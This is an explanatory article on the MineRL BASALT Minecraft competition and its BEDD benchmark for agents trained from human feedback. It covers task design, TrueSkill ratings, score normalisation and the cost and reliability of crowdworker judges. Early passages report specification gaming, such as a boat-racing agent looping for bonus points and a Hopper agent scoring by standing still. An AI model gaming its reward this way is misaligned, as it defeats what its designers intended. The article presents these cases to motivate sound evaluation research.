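# Stephanie Milani on evaluating agents without reward functions through human judgment

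## Why test agents on tasks without a reward function

Stephanie Milani studies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. She completed her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and moved to New York University's Courant Institute as an assistant professor and faculty fellow. According to her home page in February 2026, she was to join the computer science department at Johns Hopkins University that year. She helped to organise MineRL BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a competition held in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants built agents, programs that act step by step in an environment, for four tasks in the video game Minecraft. People watched recordings of the agents and decided which did better.

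Rohin Shah started the competition and led its first two papers, the *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) and the *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Milani co-authored both. She was first author of *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which reports on the second contest, and of *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which turned the competition into a standing benchmark with published data. The case for the benchmark is therefore joint work, but Milani (2026) states its premise on her own in the abstract of a seminar talk, *Rethinking AI Agents*, where she writes that complex human domains "often defy precise specification".

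### Reward functions and their failures

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward function, a programmed rule that scores the agent's behaviour as it acts. Training adjusts the agent to maximise the total score. In Go the rule is easy to write, because the game already defines who wins. Dota and StarCraft, two other games where the method had famous successes, also came with well-defined rewards, as Shah and colleagues note in the proposal.

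A score can be well defined and still be the wrong thing to maximise. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives bonus points for collecting power-ups along the course, and the agent found a loop where it could keep collecting them forever. Its score rose, but it never finished the race. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer intended.

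The proposal traces the failure to the way training uses the reward function. Training treats the function as the complete definition of good behaviour in every situation, including those the designer never pictured, when it is only evidence of what the designer wanted, and possibly poor evidence. To write a reward function that deserved such trust, a designer would have to list every outcome and constraint in advance, as Milani and colleagues put it in *BEDD*. The fix looks short for a boat race (reward finishing and ignore the power-ups), but it is hard to say what a corrected reward function would contain for "build a house that suits this village".

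BASALT was designed to test methods that learn from human feedback. "Feedback" here means anything that gives evidence of what the designer wants, such as a demonstration of the task, a comparison between two attempts, or a correction of a mistake. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains an agent to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. Shah and colleagues cite text summarisation as a success of the general approach. Nobody has a formula for which details of an article matter in a summary, but earlier researchers obtained strong summaries by training a model to imitate human ones and then to learn from people's comparisons between summaries.

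### What was wrong with the existing tests

Researchers already had plenty of such methods in 2021, but the proposal criticises how they tested them. They usually took a standard reinforcement-learning game, withheld its reward from the agent, trained the agent on some form of feedback, and then used the withheld reward to score the result. This takes few resources and lets two laboratories compare their numbers directly. But the games' designers wanted them to be hard for reward optimisers. They had no particular reason to make the goal hard to guess, and the environment often makes it obvious.

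In many Atari games, for example, an agent that fails to make the winning moves gets stuck or dies. Yuri Burda and colleagues found in 2018 that agents driven purely by curiosity, which never see the game's reward, still tend to score well on Atari. An agent has to stay alive and make progress to find something new. Shah observed in his *Alignment Newsletter* that a Pong player either hits the ball back or dies, which leaves few other goals for a learner to confuse with the right one.

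The second example comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should learn to hop forward. In 2018, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues studied GAIL, an imitation method in which a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward when its behaviour is classified as the expert's. They set the discriminator to a constant value, so the reward was $r(s,a) = \log 2$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. This reward contains no information about the expert, but it is positive at every step, so the agent collects more of it by surviving longer, and survival correlates with the true reward on Hopper. The agent reached 1,000 points, about a third of expert performance, and according to Shah it did so by standing still.

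These cases show that a middling score means little unless one knows what an agent with no feedback would have scored. Earlier methods may still have learned something. On Hopper, the agent with the constant reward reached a third of the expert's score, so a method that scored higher had presumably learned from its demonstrations. Researchers could keep the old games and report the no-feedback score beside their own.

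That remedy would leave another problem. Every learning method has settings, known as hyperparameters, that the researcher chooses before training, such as the size of the network or the speed of learning. When a true reward is available, the researcher can try many settings and keep those that earn the most, so the reward influences the agent's design even if the agent never sees it. Nobody can do this on a real task without a reward function, so the published performance may be better than the method would achieve in use. Shah, who made this argument in his summary of the post that launched BASALT, says only that the field "might" be overestimating its algorithms in this way, and he offers no measurement of how much. The suspicion is plausible, and it applies even to careful researchers.

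When the reward is known, researchers may also be tempted to replace human demonstrators. They can train one agent on the true reward and use its play as "demonstrations" for a second. In the same issue of the newsletter, Shah summarised experiments on imitation learning by Manu Orsini, Léonard Hussenot and colleagues, in which the best loss function (the quantity that training minimises) differed between synthetic and human demonstrations. People pause to think, for instance, so a recording may show them either doing nothing or doing the right thing in the same situation. Shah argues that BASALT mostly prevents this substitution without a rule against it, because an agent that could produce the synthetic demonstrations would already have solved the task.

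The organisers did not reject simulated people altogether. For quick checks of their code, the proposal suggests that entrants borrow a neighbouring Minecraft task with a known reward, chopping trees, and generate artificial comparisons between two attempts $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ from the formula

$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers } \tau_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)]}}$$

Here $R$ is the reward an attempt earned and $\beta$ sets how consistent the imaginary judge is. The judge chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always prefers the attempt with the higher reward when $\beta$ is large. Such a judge is useful for finding bugs, but it compares attempts only by $R$, so testing whether agents can do without $R$ requires other judges.

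### The four tasks

Shah states two criteria for a realistic benchmark: it should be hard to write a reward function for the tasks, and there should be many other things the agent could have been trying to do. Minecraft easily meets the second criterion because players explore, farm, build and fight, and the game does not push them towards any one of these. To meet the first, the organisers chose tasks around concepts that a program cannot easily identify, and described each task in a short paragraph of English.

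In FindCave, intended as the easiest task, the agent starts on a plain and must find a naturally formed cave. It works from the picture on the screen, as a player does. A scoring program that used the same picture would have to distinguish a cave from a ravine or a patch of shadow, and a natural cave from a hole the agent had dug. The people who recorded demonstrations for *BEDD* had explicit instructions not to dig down from the surface.

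In MakeWaterfall, the agent starts among steep hills with tools, a snowball and two buckets of water. It must create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so throwing the snowball counts as taking the picture. Judges consider both whether there is a waterfall and how pleasing the picture is. The organisers' own behavioural-cloning agent, which copied recorded play, learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not make any. The proposal suggests this is probably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

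CreateVillageAnimalPen places the agent in a village, where it must build a pen beside one of the houses and lure in two farm animals that could breed. The full instructions, which Milani and colleagues reproduce in *BEDD*, add conditions that make success harder to check. The pen needs a gate that players can easily use to enter and leave. It must hold only one kind of animal, though the agent may kill strays that wander in. The agent must not harm the village, so it can't take animals from existing pens, damage houses or farms, or attack villagers. Each condition rules out a way to satisfy the one-line description while doing something nobody wanted, and the list may not be complete.

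In BuildVillageHouse, designed to be the hardest task, the agent must build a new house in the style of the village, again without damaging the village. The style changes with the landscape. An obvious automatic score would compare the new house block by block with its neighbours and give full marks to an exact copy, but the organisers told demonstrators in their instructions that they were more interested in slight deviations within the same style.

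Shah and colleagues called their approach "no-holds-barred" because entrants could use almost any method. A team could hand-code behaviour, collect extra human data, or even try to write a reward function. The main restriction was that teams could not extract information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the organisers supplied, even during training. For example, a team could not check the game's internal data to see whether the agent was in a village and reward it for being there, because a designer working in the physical world would have no such data. To keep retraining the leading agents practical, the organisers also set limits of four days of computation and ten hours of live human feedback across the four tasks.

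The permissive rules could prove the premise wrong, since they let entrants try to write reward functions for these tasks. If that is as hard as the organisers believe, they don't need to forbid it, whereas a benchmark built on Atari does. MineRL Diamond, a sister competition with a known reward, restricted methods to keep out hand-coded knowledge of the game. In the 2022 report, Milani and colleagues explain that such restrictions create work because someone has to check compliance and keep explaining what is allowed. They instead allowed every method and offered separate research prizes for interesting ideas. As a result, a high place on the leaderboard need not reflect progress in learning from feedback, and partly scripted agents did win.

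### Could a program score the parts?

A reader of the newsletter objected in the comments that if the tasks were broken into subtasks, a program could reasonably score some of them, such as finding water, even if a person had to judge the beauty of the finished waterfall. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft but said it would defeat the purpose, because anyone with a program that scores the task can train an agent on those scores. The organisers wanted tasks for which nobody could write a reward function.

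Entrants can build their own automatic checks for parts of a task. For the 2021 contest, a team called KAIROS trained an image classifier on about 82,000 pictures that people had labelled, with caves among its twelve categories. The team scripted its FindCave agent to throw the snowball and end the attempt whenever the classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave. Even with this check, KAIROS finished only slightly above the organisers' baseline on that task, with a rating of −0.23 against −0.26 from the judges' comparisons, according to the 2021 report by Shah and colleagues. Recognising a cave is of little help to an agent that seldom reaches one, and a classifier can be confident but wrong.

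But Shah's answer does not cover a check that only the organisers can run. The game's internal state records exactly where the agent is, and entrants may not use it. A referee program with access to that state could in principle mark FindCave without giving teams a reward to train on, provided they could not submit repeatedly and tune their agents to the marks. Shah conceded this in a parenthesis, saying that the organisers had considered tasks of this kind but had not come up with any they liked as well. The organisers did not have to use human judges to check whether an agent entered a cave or whether two cows were in a pen, so their decision to use human judges throughout was partly a preference about tasks.

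A record of block positions can't determine whether a waterfall is beautiful, because that is a matter of taste. The form that judges filled in for the 2022 contest separates such questions from factual ones. For MakeWaterfall, it asks whether each player created a waterfall and ended the video looking at it, and then asks which player chose the better location and took the better picture. The winning agent that year, from a team called GoUp, created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to that of human players but did much worse on location and picture. As Milani and colleagues point out in *BEDD*, a yes-or-no check would have missed most of the difference between the agent and the human players.

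By then the organisers had also softened their view of automatic scoring. *BEDD* offers rough proxies for progress, such as counting right mouse clicks to estimate how many blocks an agent has placed, but warns against training on them directly because agents can easily exploit them. Milani and colleagues propose training models on the published human comparisons to predict which agent a person would prefer, giving researchers quick feedback during development. They hope such models will serve as reward functions too, but they still argue that people must do the final evaluation.

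### Governance and value alignment

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues hope this research will be useful beyond Minecraft. They argue that legislators cannot simply require AI to be "fair" or "safe", because nobody knows how to define those terms or build systems that meet them. A law could instead require developers to use human feedback to train their systems to match the conception of fairness that a "reasonable person" would agree with. Their example is a recommender system trained to promote what people predict would improve the user's well-being. They also present the work as progress on value alignment, the problem of building agents that pursue our objectives. Some researchers think solving this problem is necessary to prevent a catastrophe once agents become powerful enough.

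A footnote to the recommender example limits the claim. People may reasonably disagree about what improves somebody's well-being, and learning from feedback can only match a particular person's predictions, without resolving the disagreement. This restricts the legal proposal more seriously than its place in a footnote suggests, because under a standard based on what a reasonable person would accept, someone must still decide whose judgments the developers should collect.

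## From pairs of videos to a ranking

BASALT's judges compared two recordings at a time rather than scoring each agent on its own. The organisers computed the final ranking from thousands of these comparisons.

### What a judge sees

The organisers first run every agent in test worlds that the teams have not seen. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same starting point and surroundings. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues list eleven seeds for each task and ask researchers to use them only for testing. Judges always compare two recordings from the same seed, so neither agent benefits from starting closer to a cave.

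When a judge opened the evaluation page in 2022, the software picked one of the four tasks at random. It then used the current ratings to choose the pair of agents whose comparison should reduce uncertainty the most. A close match is more informative than one between an expert player and an agent that acts at random, where the result is almost certain. This way of choosing pairs makes plain win percentages misleading, because a strong agent mostly meets other strong agents and may win only half its matches. The ranking therefore has to account for who played whom.

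The page showed the task description above the two videos. Judges could also watch example videos of good performances, with explanations of what made them good. In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues had planned to show every judge such examples before the first match, so that judges' standards would vary less.

The specific questions appeared below the videos. Judges answered the factual ones for each player separately, and could answer the comparative ones with left, right, draw or "N/A". Every task included a question about which player seemed more human-like. Finally, judges chose the left or right player as better overall, or called it a draw. This answer determines the ranking, and judges had to justify it in at least 100 characters.

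A full form has between seven and eleven answers, depending on the task, and the 3,049 forms in *BEDD* contain 27,905 answers. Only the overall answer on each form counts towards the ranking. Judges were told that the specific questions might help them decide, but they were given no weights, so each judge had to choose how much a missing gate matters compared with a badly placed pen. If the organisers had fixed the weights, they would have written part of the scoring rule that BASALT does without.

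### How TrueSkill updates a rating

The organisers used TrueSkill to turn the overall answers into ratings. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel presented this Bayesian system in *TrueSkill* as a way to match players of similar skill on Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service. It starts with a belief about each player's skill and revises that belief after every match. BASALT kept separate ratings for each task.

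The belief about player $i$'s skill is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The mean is the best estimate of the skill, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty. A player's performance varies between matches, so the performance $p_i$ in a given match follows another normal distribution, centred on the player's true skill with a fixed standard deviation $\beta$. Player 1 wins if $p_1 - p_2 > \varepsilon$. If the two performances differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, the match is a draw.

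The draw margin $\varepsilon$ comes from an assumed probability $q$ that two equally skilled players will draw:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{2}\,\beta\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\phi$ below is its density. For two players, the update after a match needs three quantities:

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2, \qquad t=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{c}, \qquad e=\frac{\varepsilon}{c}$$

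The new means and variances are then

$$\mu_1 \leftarrow \mu_1+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{c}V, \qquad \mu_2 \leftarrow \mu_2-\frac{\sigma_2^2}{c}V, \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}W\right)$$

$V$ controls how far the means move and $W$ how much the uncertainty shrinks. If player 1 wins,

$$V=\frac{\phi(t-e)}{\Phi(t-e)}, \qquad W=V\,(V+t-e)$$

and if the match is a draw,

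$$V=\frac{\phi(e+t)-\phi(e-t)}{\Phi(e-t)-\Phi(-e-t)}, \qquad W=V^2+\frac{(e-t)\,\phi(e-t)+(e+t)\,\phi(e+t)}{\Phi(e-t)-\Phi(-e-t)}$$

Surprising results have the largest effect. Suppose one agent's mean is 20 points above another's, both deviations are 2, and the other settings are the usual ones below. Each mean moves by about 0.003 points if the favourite wins and about 2.1 points if it loses.

Heungsub Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), a Python package that implements the system, has a worked example with two new players. Both start with a mean of 25 and a deviation of 8.33, $\beta$ is 4.17, and the assumed draw rate is 10%. Before each match the package adds a tiny amount to both variances, because a person's skill may change over time. This gives $c \approx 13.18$ and $\varepsilon \approx 0.74$. If player 1 wins, $V \approx 0.834$ and $W \approx 0.649$, so the means move by $5.27 \times 0.834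 \approx 4.4$ points, to 29.4 and 20.6, and both deviations fall to 7.17. After a draw the means stay at 25, because the players started with equal ratings, and the deviations fall further, to 6.46. A draw gives more precise information than a win because the draw margin is narrow, so the two performances must have been almost equal.

That reasoning depends on the assumed draw rate, and the BASALT papers do not state the rate the organisers used. For the procedure, *BEDD* refers readers to the 2022 report, which gives no figure, and to the evaluation server's code. Lee advises users to match the setting to the share of draws in their own game, and judges in the 2021 contest answered "draw" 80% of the time. Raising the assumed rate from 10% to 80% widens the margin from 0.74 to about 7.55 points. The same first win then moves each mean by about 6.3 points instead of 4.4, because a player has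 to outperform the other by much more to win. The deviations fall to 6.99 after a win and 6.68 after a draw. The order of the agents would probably be much the same under either setting, but the distances between them would change, and the final scores depend on those distances.

### Elo and individual marks as alternatives

The best-known alternative is Elo, the rating system used in chess. The winner of a game takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is more surprising. *BEDD* gives two main reasons for preferring TrueSkill. It can process matches between more than two players, which could make human evaluation cheaper, and it estimates the uncertainty of each rating. Because of that estimate, a new agent's rating changes quickly while an established agent's rating stays fairly stable.

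BASALT did not use TrueSkill's multi-player feature because its judges saw only two agents at a time. Microsoft estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to identify skill in two-player matches but only 3 in eight-player matches. If judges could rank eight videos at once as reliably as they compare two, they would need to watch only a quarter as many recordings. It is doubtful that people can do this with eight attempts to build a house, some of them several minutes long.

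Unlike plain Elo, TrueSkill estimates the uncertainty in its ratings, but other methods do too. Herbrich and colleagues credit an earlier chess system, Mark Glickman's Glicko, with the idea of representing a player's skill by a mean and a variance. Researchers can also fit the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind the common logistic version of Elo, to all the comparisons at once and compute standard errors in the usual way. TrueSkill processes matches one by one and approximates after each, so the order of the matches can slightly affect the ratings. That is reasonable for a gaming service that must update ratings after every game, but the BASALT organisers needed scores only once, after all the judging, so a single fit to all the comparisons would suit BASALT in this respect.

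Herbrich and colleagues used TrueSkill and Elo to predict the results of one-against-one games in the test version of the video game Halo 2. TrueSkill was wrong in 32.4% of the games and Elo in 33.2%. Each system then picked the fifth of the games it rated as most evenly matched, and the other system predicted those. Elo was wrong in 40.6% of TrueSkill's picks, and TrueSkill was wrong in 30.8% of Elo's. This suggests that TrueSkill is better at identifying close matches, which is useful when software has to choose the next pair for a paid judge. Its explicit treatment of draws also matters for BASALT, though *BEDD* does not list it among the reasons. When two equally rated players draw, their Elo ratings do not change, but TrueSkill's uncertainty about both decreases.

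The organisers could also have asked judges to mark each agent separately. Milani and colleagues object that it is unclear how to mark an agent that completes only part of a task, or how to keep marks consistent across agents. They add that separate marks provide no uncertainty estimate, but this is wrong if several judges mark each agent, since an average of several marks has a standard error. Consistency is a more serious problem, but the organisers' own practice shows a partial remedy. According to *MineRL BASALT Competition*, the contest's rules page on its host platform, AIcrowd, organisers in 2022 graded a single recording per task for the provisional leaderboard, on a scale where 1 meant the level of a random agent, 2 the level of the baseline and 5 human level. They wanted only a rough ordering and did not use these grades in the final evaluation.

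The form's factual questions also assess agents individually. Their answers do not depend on the other video, so the share of an agent's recordings that get a yes can be interpreted on its own, unlike an overall rating.

### Combining the four tasks

An agent's four ratings have to become one score before anyone can award a prize. The organisers discard the deviations at this point and use only the means. If $x$ is an agent's mean rating on a task, and $m$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of those means across all the agents, the agent's score on the task is

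$$\frac{x-m}{\max(s,\,1)}$$

The final ranking uses the average over the four tasks. Subtracting $m$ puts the average agent at zero. Dividing by $s$ should prevent a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the result.

The plan in the proposal was to divide by $s$ alone. Shah and colleagues explain in the 2021 report that they set a floor of 1 because $s$ is tiny when all the agents behave alike on a task, and dividing by it would turn accidental differences into large ones. The table below shows how much the floor matters in the 2021 results. Its last column and bottom row are calculated from the published scores.

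| Entry | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse | Average | Average without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation, all 11 entries | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.09 | | |

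KAIROS won because of its score on MakeWaterfall. On the other three tasks, it averaged −0.05, compared with 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. Without the floor, KAIROS would have finished fourth and obsidian first.

The floor is easy to defend for BuildVillageHouse. The eleven ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points, on a scale where an agent rated a whole point higher has about a 57% chance of performing better in a single match (with the usual $\beta$). Dividing by 0.09 would have raised mina's score on the task from 0.18 to almost 2, for a house that judges could hardly tell from the others. But the floor also applied to FindCave and CreateVillageAnimalPen, where the agents differed more, and it reduced the influence of both tasks relative to MakeWaterfall. The organisers had to choose between giving the tasks equal weight and limiting the effect of noise, and their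 choice decided the winner.

### How certain the 2021 order was

Shah and colleagues report that TrueSkill's deviation for a submission was typically about 0.7 at the end of the judging. With the usual settings, one match can add at most $1/(2\beta^2) \approx 0.029$ to the inverse variance $1/\sigma^2$, so an agent needs at least 70 matches on a task to reach that deviation. For eleven agents and four tasks, this comes to at least 1,540 matches, which is consistent with the "thousands of comparisons" in the report.

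The public leaderboard, which used comparisons from visitors and fellow entrants, was much less precise. AIcrowd lists six graded submissions with deviations between 2.6 and 2.8. Unsurprisingly, the final ranking looked completely different.

Even a deviation of 0.7 is too large to separate the top three. If the errors are independent across tasks, an average over four tasks has a deviation of up to $0.7/\sqrt{4} = 0.35$. If the two teams' errors are also independent, the difference between their averages has a deviation of up to $0.35\sqrt{2} \approx 0.5$. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06 and NotYourRL by 0.12. On these figures, the chance that obsidian was really better than KAIROS is about 45%. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that a second evaluation would have ordered the top three differently. First prize was $5,000 and third prize $2,000, according to AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*.

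The figure of 0.5 is probably too high. On MakeWaterfall the organisers divided the ratings by their own spread, which was at least 1, and this shrinks the errors too. BuildVillageHouse gives a stronger reason to doubt the figure. If each rating on that task had an independent error of 0.7, eleven equally good agents would show a spread of about 0.7 by chance, but the actual spread was 0.09. This may be because nearly every match on the task was a draw. Each draw reduces the deviation by an amount that depends on the assumed draw rate, while the means hardly move. In that case, TrueSkill's deviation can overstate how much the ratings would change if the judging were repeated.

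This does not establish the order of the top three, because the gap between first and third would reach two standard deviations only if the true error were about an eighth of the estimate. It matters more for the gap of 0.50 between third and fourth place. Shah and colleagues describe the difference between the top three and everyone else as large. That gap is only one standard deviation by the cautious estimate, but if the true error is half the estimate, the evidence for a leading group of three is fairly good.

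### Comparing scores across years

A BASALT score is meaningful only relative to the agents in the comparison. In TrueSkill, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two agents' skills, so adding ten points to every agent's skill would leave every prediction the same. The normalisation also makes scores depend on the pool. If the organisers had added two expert players to the 2021 pool, the average rating would have risen and every agent's score would have fallen, although no agent had become worse. A score of 0.6 in 2021 can therefore represent a quite different ability from a score of 0.6 in 2022.

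The two contests had no common opponent to link them. The organisers supplied a behavioural-cloning baseline in both years, but they built the 2022 version on VPT, a large model that OpenAI had already trained on Minecraft videos.

For 2022, the organisers added recordings of two human experts and an agent that acted at random. In that year's report, Milani and colleagues give the two people average scores of 2.43 and 2.17 and the random agent −1.35. With these reference points, a reader can work out how far an agent has come on a task from random play towards human play:

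$$\frac{x-x_{\text{random}}}{x_{\text{human}}-x_{\text{random}}}$$

The pool's average and the divisor cancel out of this fraction, so it is less sensitive to who else entered, but it still depends on which human serves as the standard. On FindCave, the two experts scored 2.52 and 1.94, a wider gap than between first and third place on the 2021 leaderboard.

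## What human judges cost and how far to trust them

In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues called human evaluation "an unavoidable evil" because any other way of scoring would probably need the formal specification that the tasks lack. They expected judges to vary, and sometimes to give weight to the wrong things. Misplaced weight worried them little within the contest, because teams were supposed to build agents that the judges would prefer, whatever the organisers cared about. Outside a contest, they added, somebody has to check that the judges' opinions match what is really valuable.

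### Recruiting and screening

In 2021 the organisers hired a small pool of contractors. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for the comparisons, so each must have made hundreds on average. The organisers had planned two weeks for judging but finished only about a week before the December workshop, and they advised future organisers to allow three months.

For 2022 they moved to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short tasks for pay. Workers could see the job only if they had completed at least 10,000 tasks and clients had accepted at least 99% of their work. They then took a short Minecraft quiz, with questions such as what a bed does and which creatures can hurt the player. To pass, they had to get at least 65% of the checkboxes right, including those that should be left blank. Someone ticking at random would get about half right, so a pass shows only basic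 familiarity with the game.

Sixty-five workers supplied the answers that counted. About ten of them gave more than 100 answers each, so that small group did at least a third of the judging. In the 2022 report, Milani and colleagues nonetheless take the busiest worker's share, 10% of the answers, as a sign of healthy diversity.

### Written reasons and AI-generated text

The organisers checked the judges' written justifications by hand and removed 417 answers (12% of the total) for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text, which left 3,049. Milani and colleagues found that the explanations helped substantially with filtering, and they recommend the same procedure to other contests. In one FindCave answer that was kept, the judge wrote that the better player had explored a lot while the other "went AFK" (away from the keyboard), a detail that would have been hard to invent without watching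 the videos.

The filter catches careless judges better than mistaken ones, since a judge who overlooks a gap in the fence can still write a sensible paragraph about the pen. It also relies on careless judges writing noticeably poor explanations. The judging ran from November 2022 to January 2023, just as OpenAI released ChatGPT, and workers can now get a fluent explanation with no effort. Across seven survey studies, *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers after 2022 than before.

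The recruitment platform seems to matter a great deal. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a service aimed at academics, and admitted only workers with approval rates above 98%. Its detection rules flagged 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using language models, against 8% of the 50 on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together.

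These samples are small, and detection rules make mistakes. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) has more direct evidence from Prolific, where researchers matched the submission records of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with chat histories the users had donated. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mainly from a few workers, but clients routinely approved them, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that a worker does the job without AI. Mechanical Turk remains popular. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers and found that 47% had used it and 53% had used Prolific, most often to evaluate the output of AI models.

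None of this work tested people who judge gameplay videos, and the 2022 BASALT answers were collected no later than the first weeks of ChatGPT. Anyone repeating the procedure today should check the judges' choices as well as their written explanations, which is possible with the 2022 pool because it includes two experts and a random agent. A worker who often prefers the random agent to an expert is probably not watching the videos, however good the explanation. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues suggest a similar check on the combined answers, in which the random agent should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village. The 2022 judges pass a basic version of this check as a group, since their overall answers rank both experts at the top and the random agent at the bottom on all four tasks.

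### What the judging cost

The estimate in the 2021 proposal was about $100 per submission. In 2022 the organisers spent $14,849.16, according to Milani and colleagues, or about $4.87 for each valid answer and $870 for each of the 17 agents. Part of the cost came from overestimating how long an answer would take. The organisers expected 15 minutes and offered $3.75 per answer, to pay $15 an hour, but workers needed only about five minutes and so earned roughly $44 an hour. At the intended rate, the 273 hours of judging would have cost about $4,100 before fees and bonuses.

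The average also understates the price of adding one agent later. Each comparison involves two agents, so its cost is split between them. The 3,049 answers gave each agent about 360 comparisons over the four tasks. Getting as many for one new agent means paying in full for all 360, about $1,750 at the 2022 price.

The short judging times also raise doubts about quality. Judges spent an average of 6.3 minutes on a BuildVillageHouse comparison, including filling in the form and writing the explanation. People recording demonstrations took about 6.5 minutes to build one house. Either the agents' videos were much shorter or many judges skipped through them. Skipping does no harm if an agent stands still for ten minutes, but a judge who skips can miss the moment when an agent damages a neighbour's house.

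### The public leaderboard

Paid judging was expensive, so the organisers planned to use it only at the end of the 2021 contest. Until then, teams would have to rely on the public leaderboard. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues required teams to judge other agents each time they resubmitted, and estimated that a new set of four agents would need one or two hours of comparisons. The organisers also gave five lottery prizes to people who had judged.

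The leaderboard still attracted too few votes to predict the final ranking, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that teams therefore lacked good feedback while developing their agents. The organisers had planned to judge only the top submissions on the public leaderboard if they received more than they could afford to judge. In a larger contest, this rule might have eliminated the eventual winner before any paid judge had seen it.

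### What a draw means

The share of draws fell from 80% in 2021 to 28% for FindCave, 31% for MakeWaterfall and 44% for each of the village tasks in 2022. Better agents may explain the fall. Most of the 2022 teams built on a model that could already move around Minecraft, so judges could look at how well the agents placed blocks instead of whether they got anywhere. But Milani and colleagues warn that the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk may be responsible. The pool of players had also changed, and matches against an expert or a random agent tend to have a clear winner. Researchers could test the effect of the pool by removing the three expert and random players from the published data and counting the draws again. They would have to show the 2021 recordings to new judges to separate the effect of better agents from that of different judges.

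A draw can mean that both agents did well, that both failed, or that the judge couldn't decide. The MakeWaterfall form instructed judges to select "Draw" for the better location if neither player had made a waterfall. TrueSkill treats every draw on the overall question as a sign that the two performances were nearly equal.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, of which 30–40% were draws. They had four rating systems predict each result from earlier ones, with and without updating the ratings after draws. Skipping those updates improved predictions on average by 0.5% for TrueSkill and by up to 3% for Elo. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions, while the closeness of the two chatbots' ratings made hardly any difference. However, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments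 Are Enough?*, found that ties are most common between models that judges prefer about equally often.

In BASALT, draws were most common on the hardest tasks, which suggests that both agents often failed. The judges' explanations fit this reading. An automatic measure of sentiment rated 57% of them positive for CreateVillageAnimalPen, compared with about 80% for FindCave, and Milani and colleagues suggest that both agents may have had problems on the harder tasks. A draw would bring two agents' ratings closer even if they failed to build a house for different reasons, such as one never placing a block and the other building walls that collapse.

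Frequent ties do not necessarily make a ranking unreliable. In a simulation with five text-generation models, *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that the ranking stayed strongly correlated (0.8) even when half the results were ties. The ties were artificial, though, and real ones may affect some agents more than others.

Draws also make small differences expensive to detect. Suppose that judges who choose a winner prefer the better agent with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta$. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, Lee gives the number of decisive judgments as

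$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

If judges prefer one agent 56% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.06 and $n$ is about 731. Since 37% of the 2022 answers were draws, BASALT would need about 1,160 comparisons to get that many decisive answers, costing about $5,700 for one pair of agents on one task. The 2022 judges made fewer than six comparisons per pair and task on average. TrueSkill can add indirect evidence from matches against other opponents, but two agents may still differ even if it doesn't separate them.

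### Disagreement between judges

Neither *BEDD* nor the 2022 report gives any measure of how often two judges agreed on the same pair, so we can't tell how much of the noise comes from carelessness and how much from differences in taste. Better screening would reduce carelessness, but if experienced players disagree about what makes a waterfall beautiful, a single ranking hides that disagreement. There is also no human standard to compare with a program that predicts judges' answers.

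The published data may allow an estimate of how consistent the verdicts are. Seventeen agents form 136 pairs, which over eleven seeds gives about 1,500 possible pairs of recordings for each task. Judges gave between 682 and 914 answers per task, so many pairs of recordings should have come up more than once. *BEDD* records which videos each judge saw, and a researcher could look for these repeats and count how often the verdicts matched.

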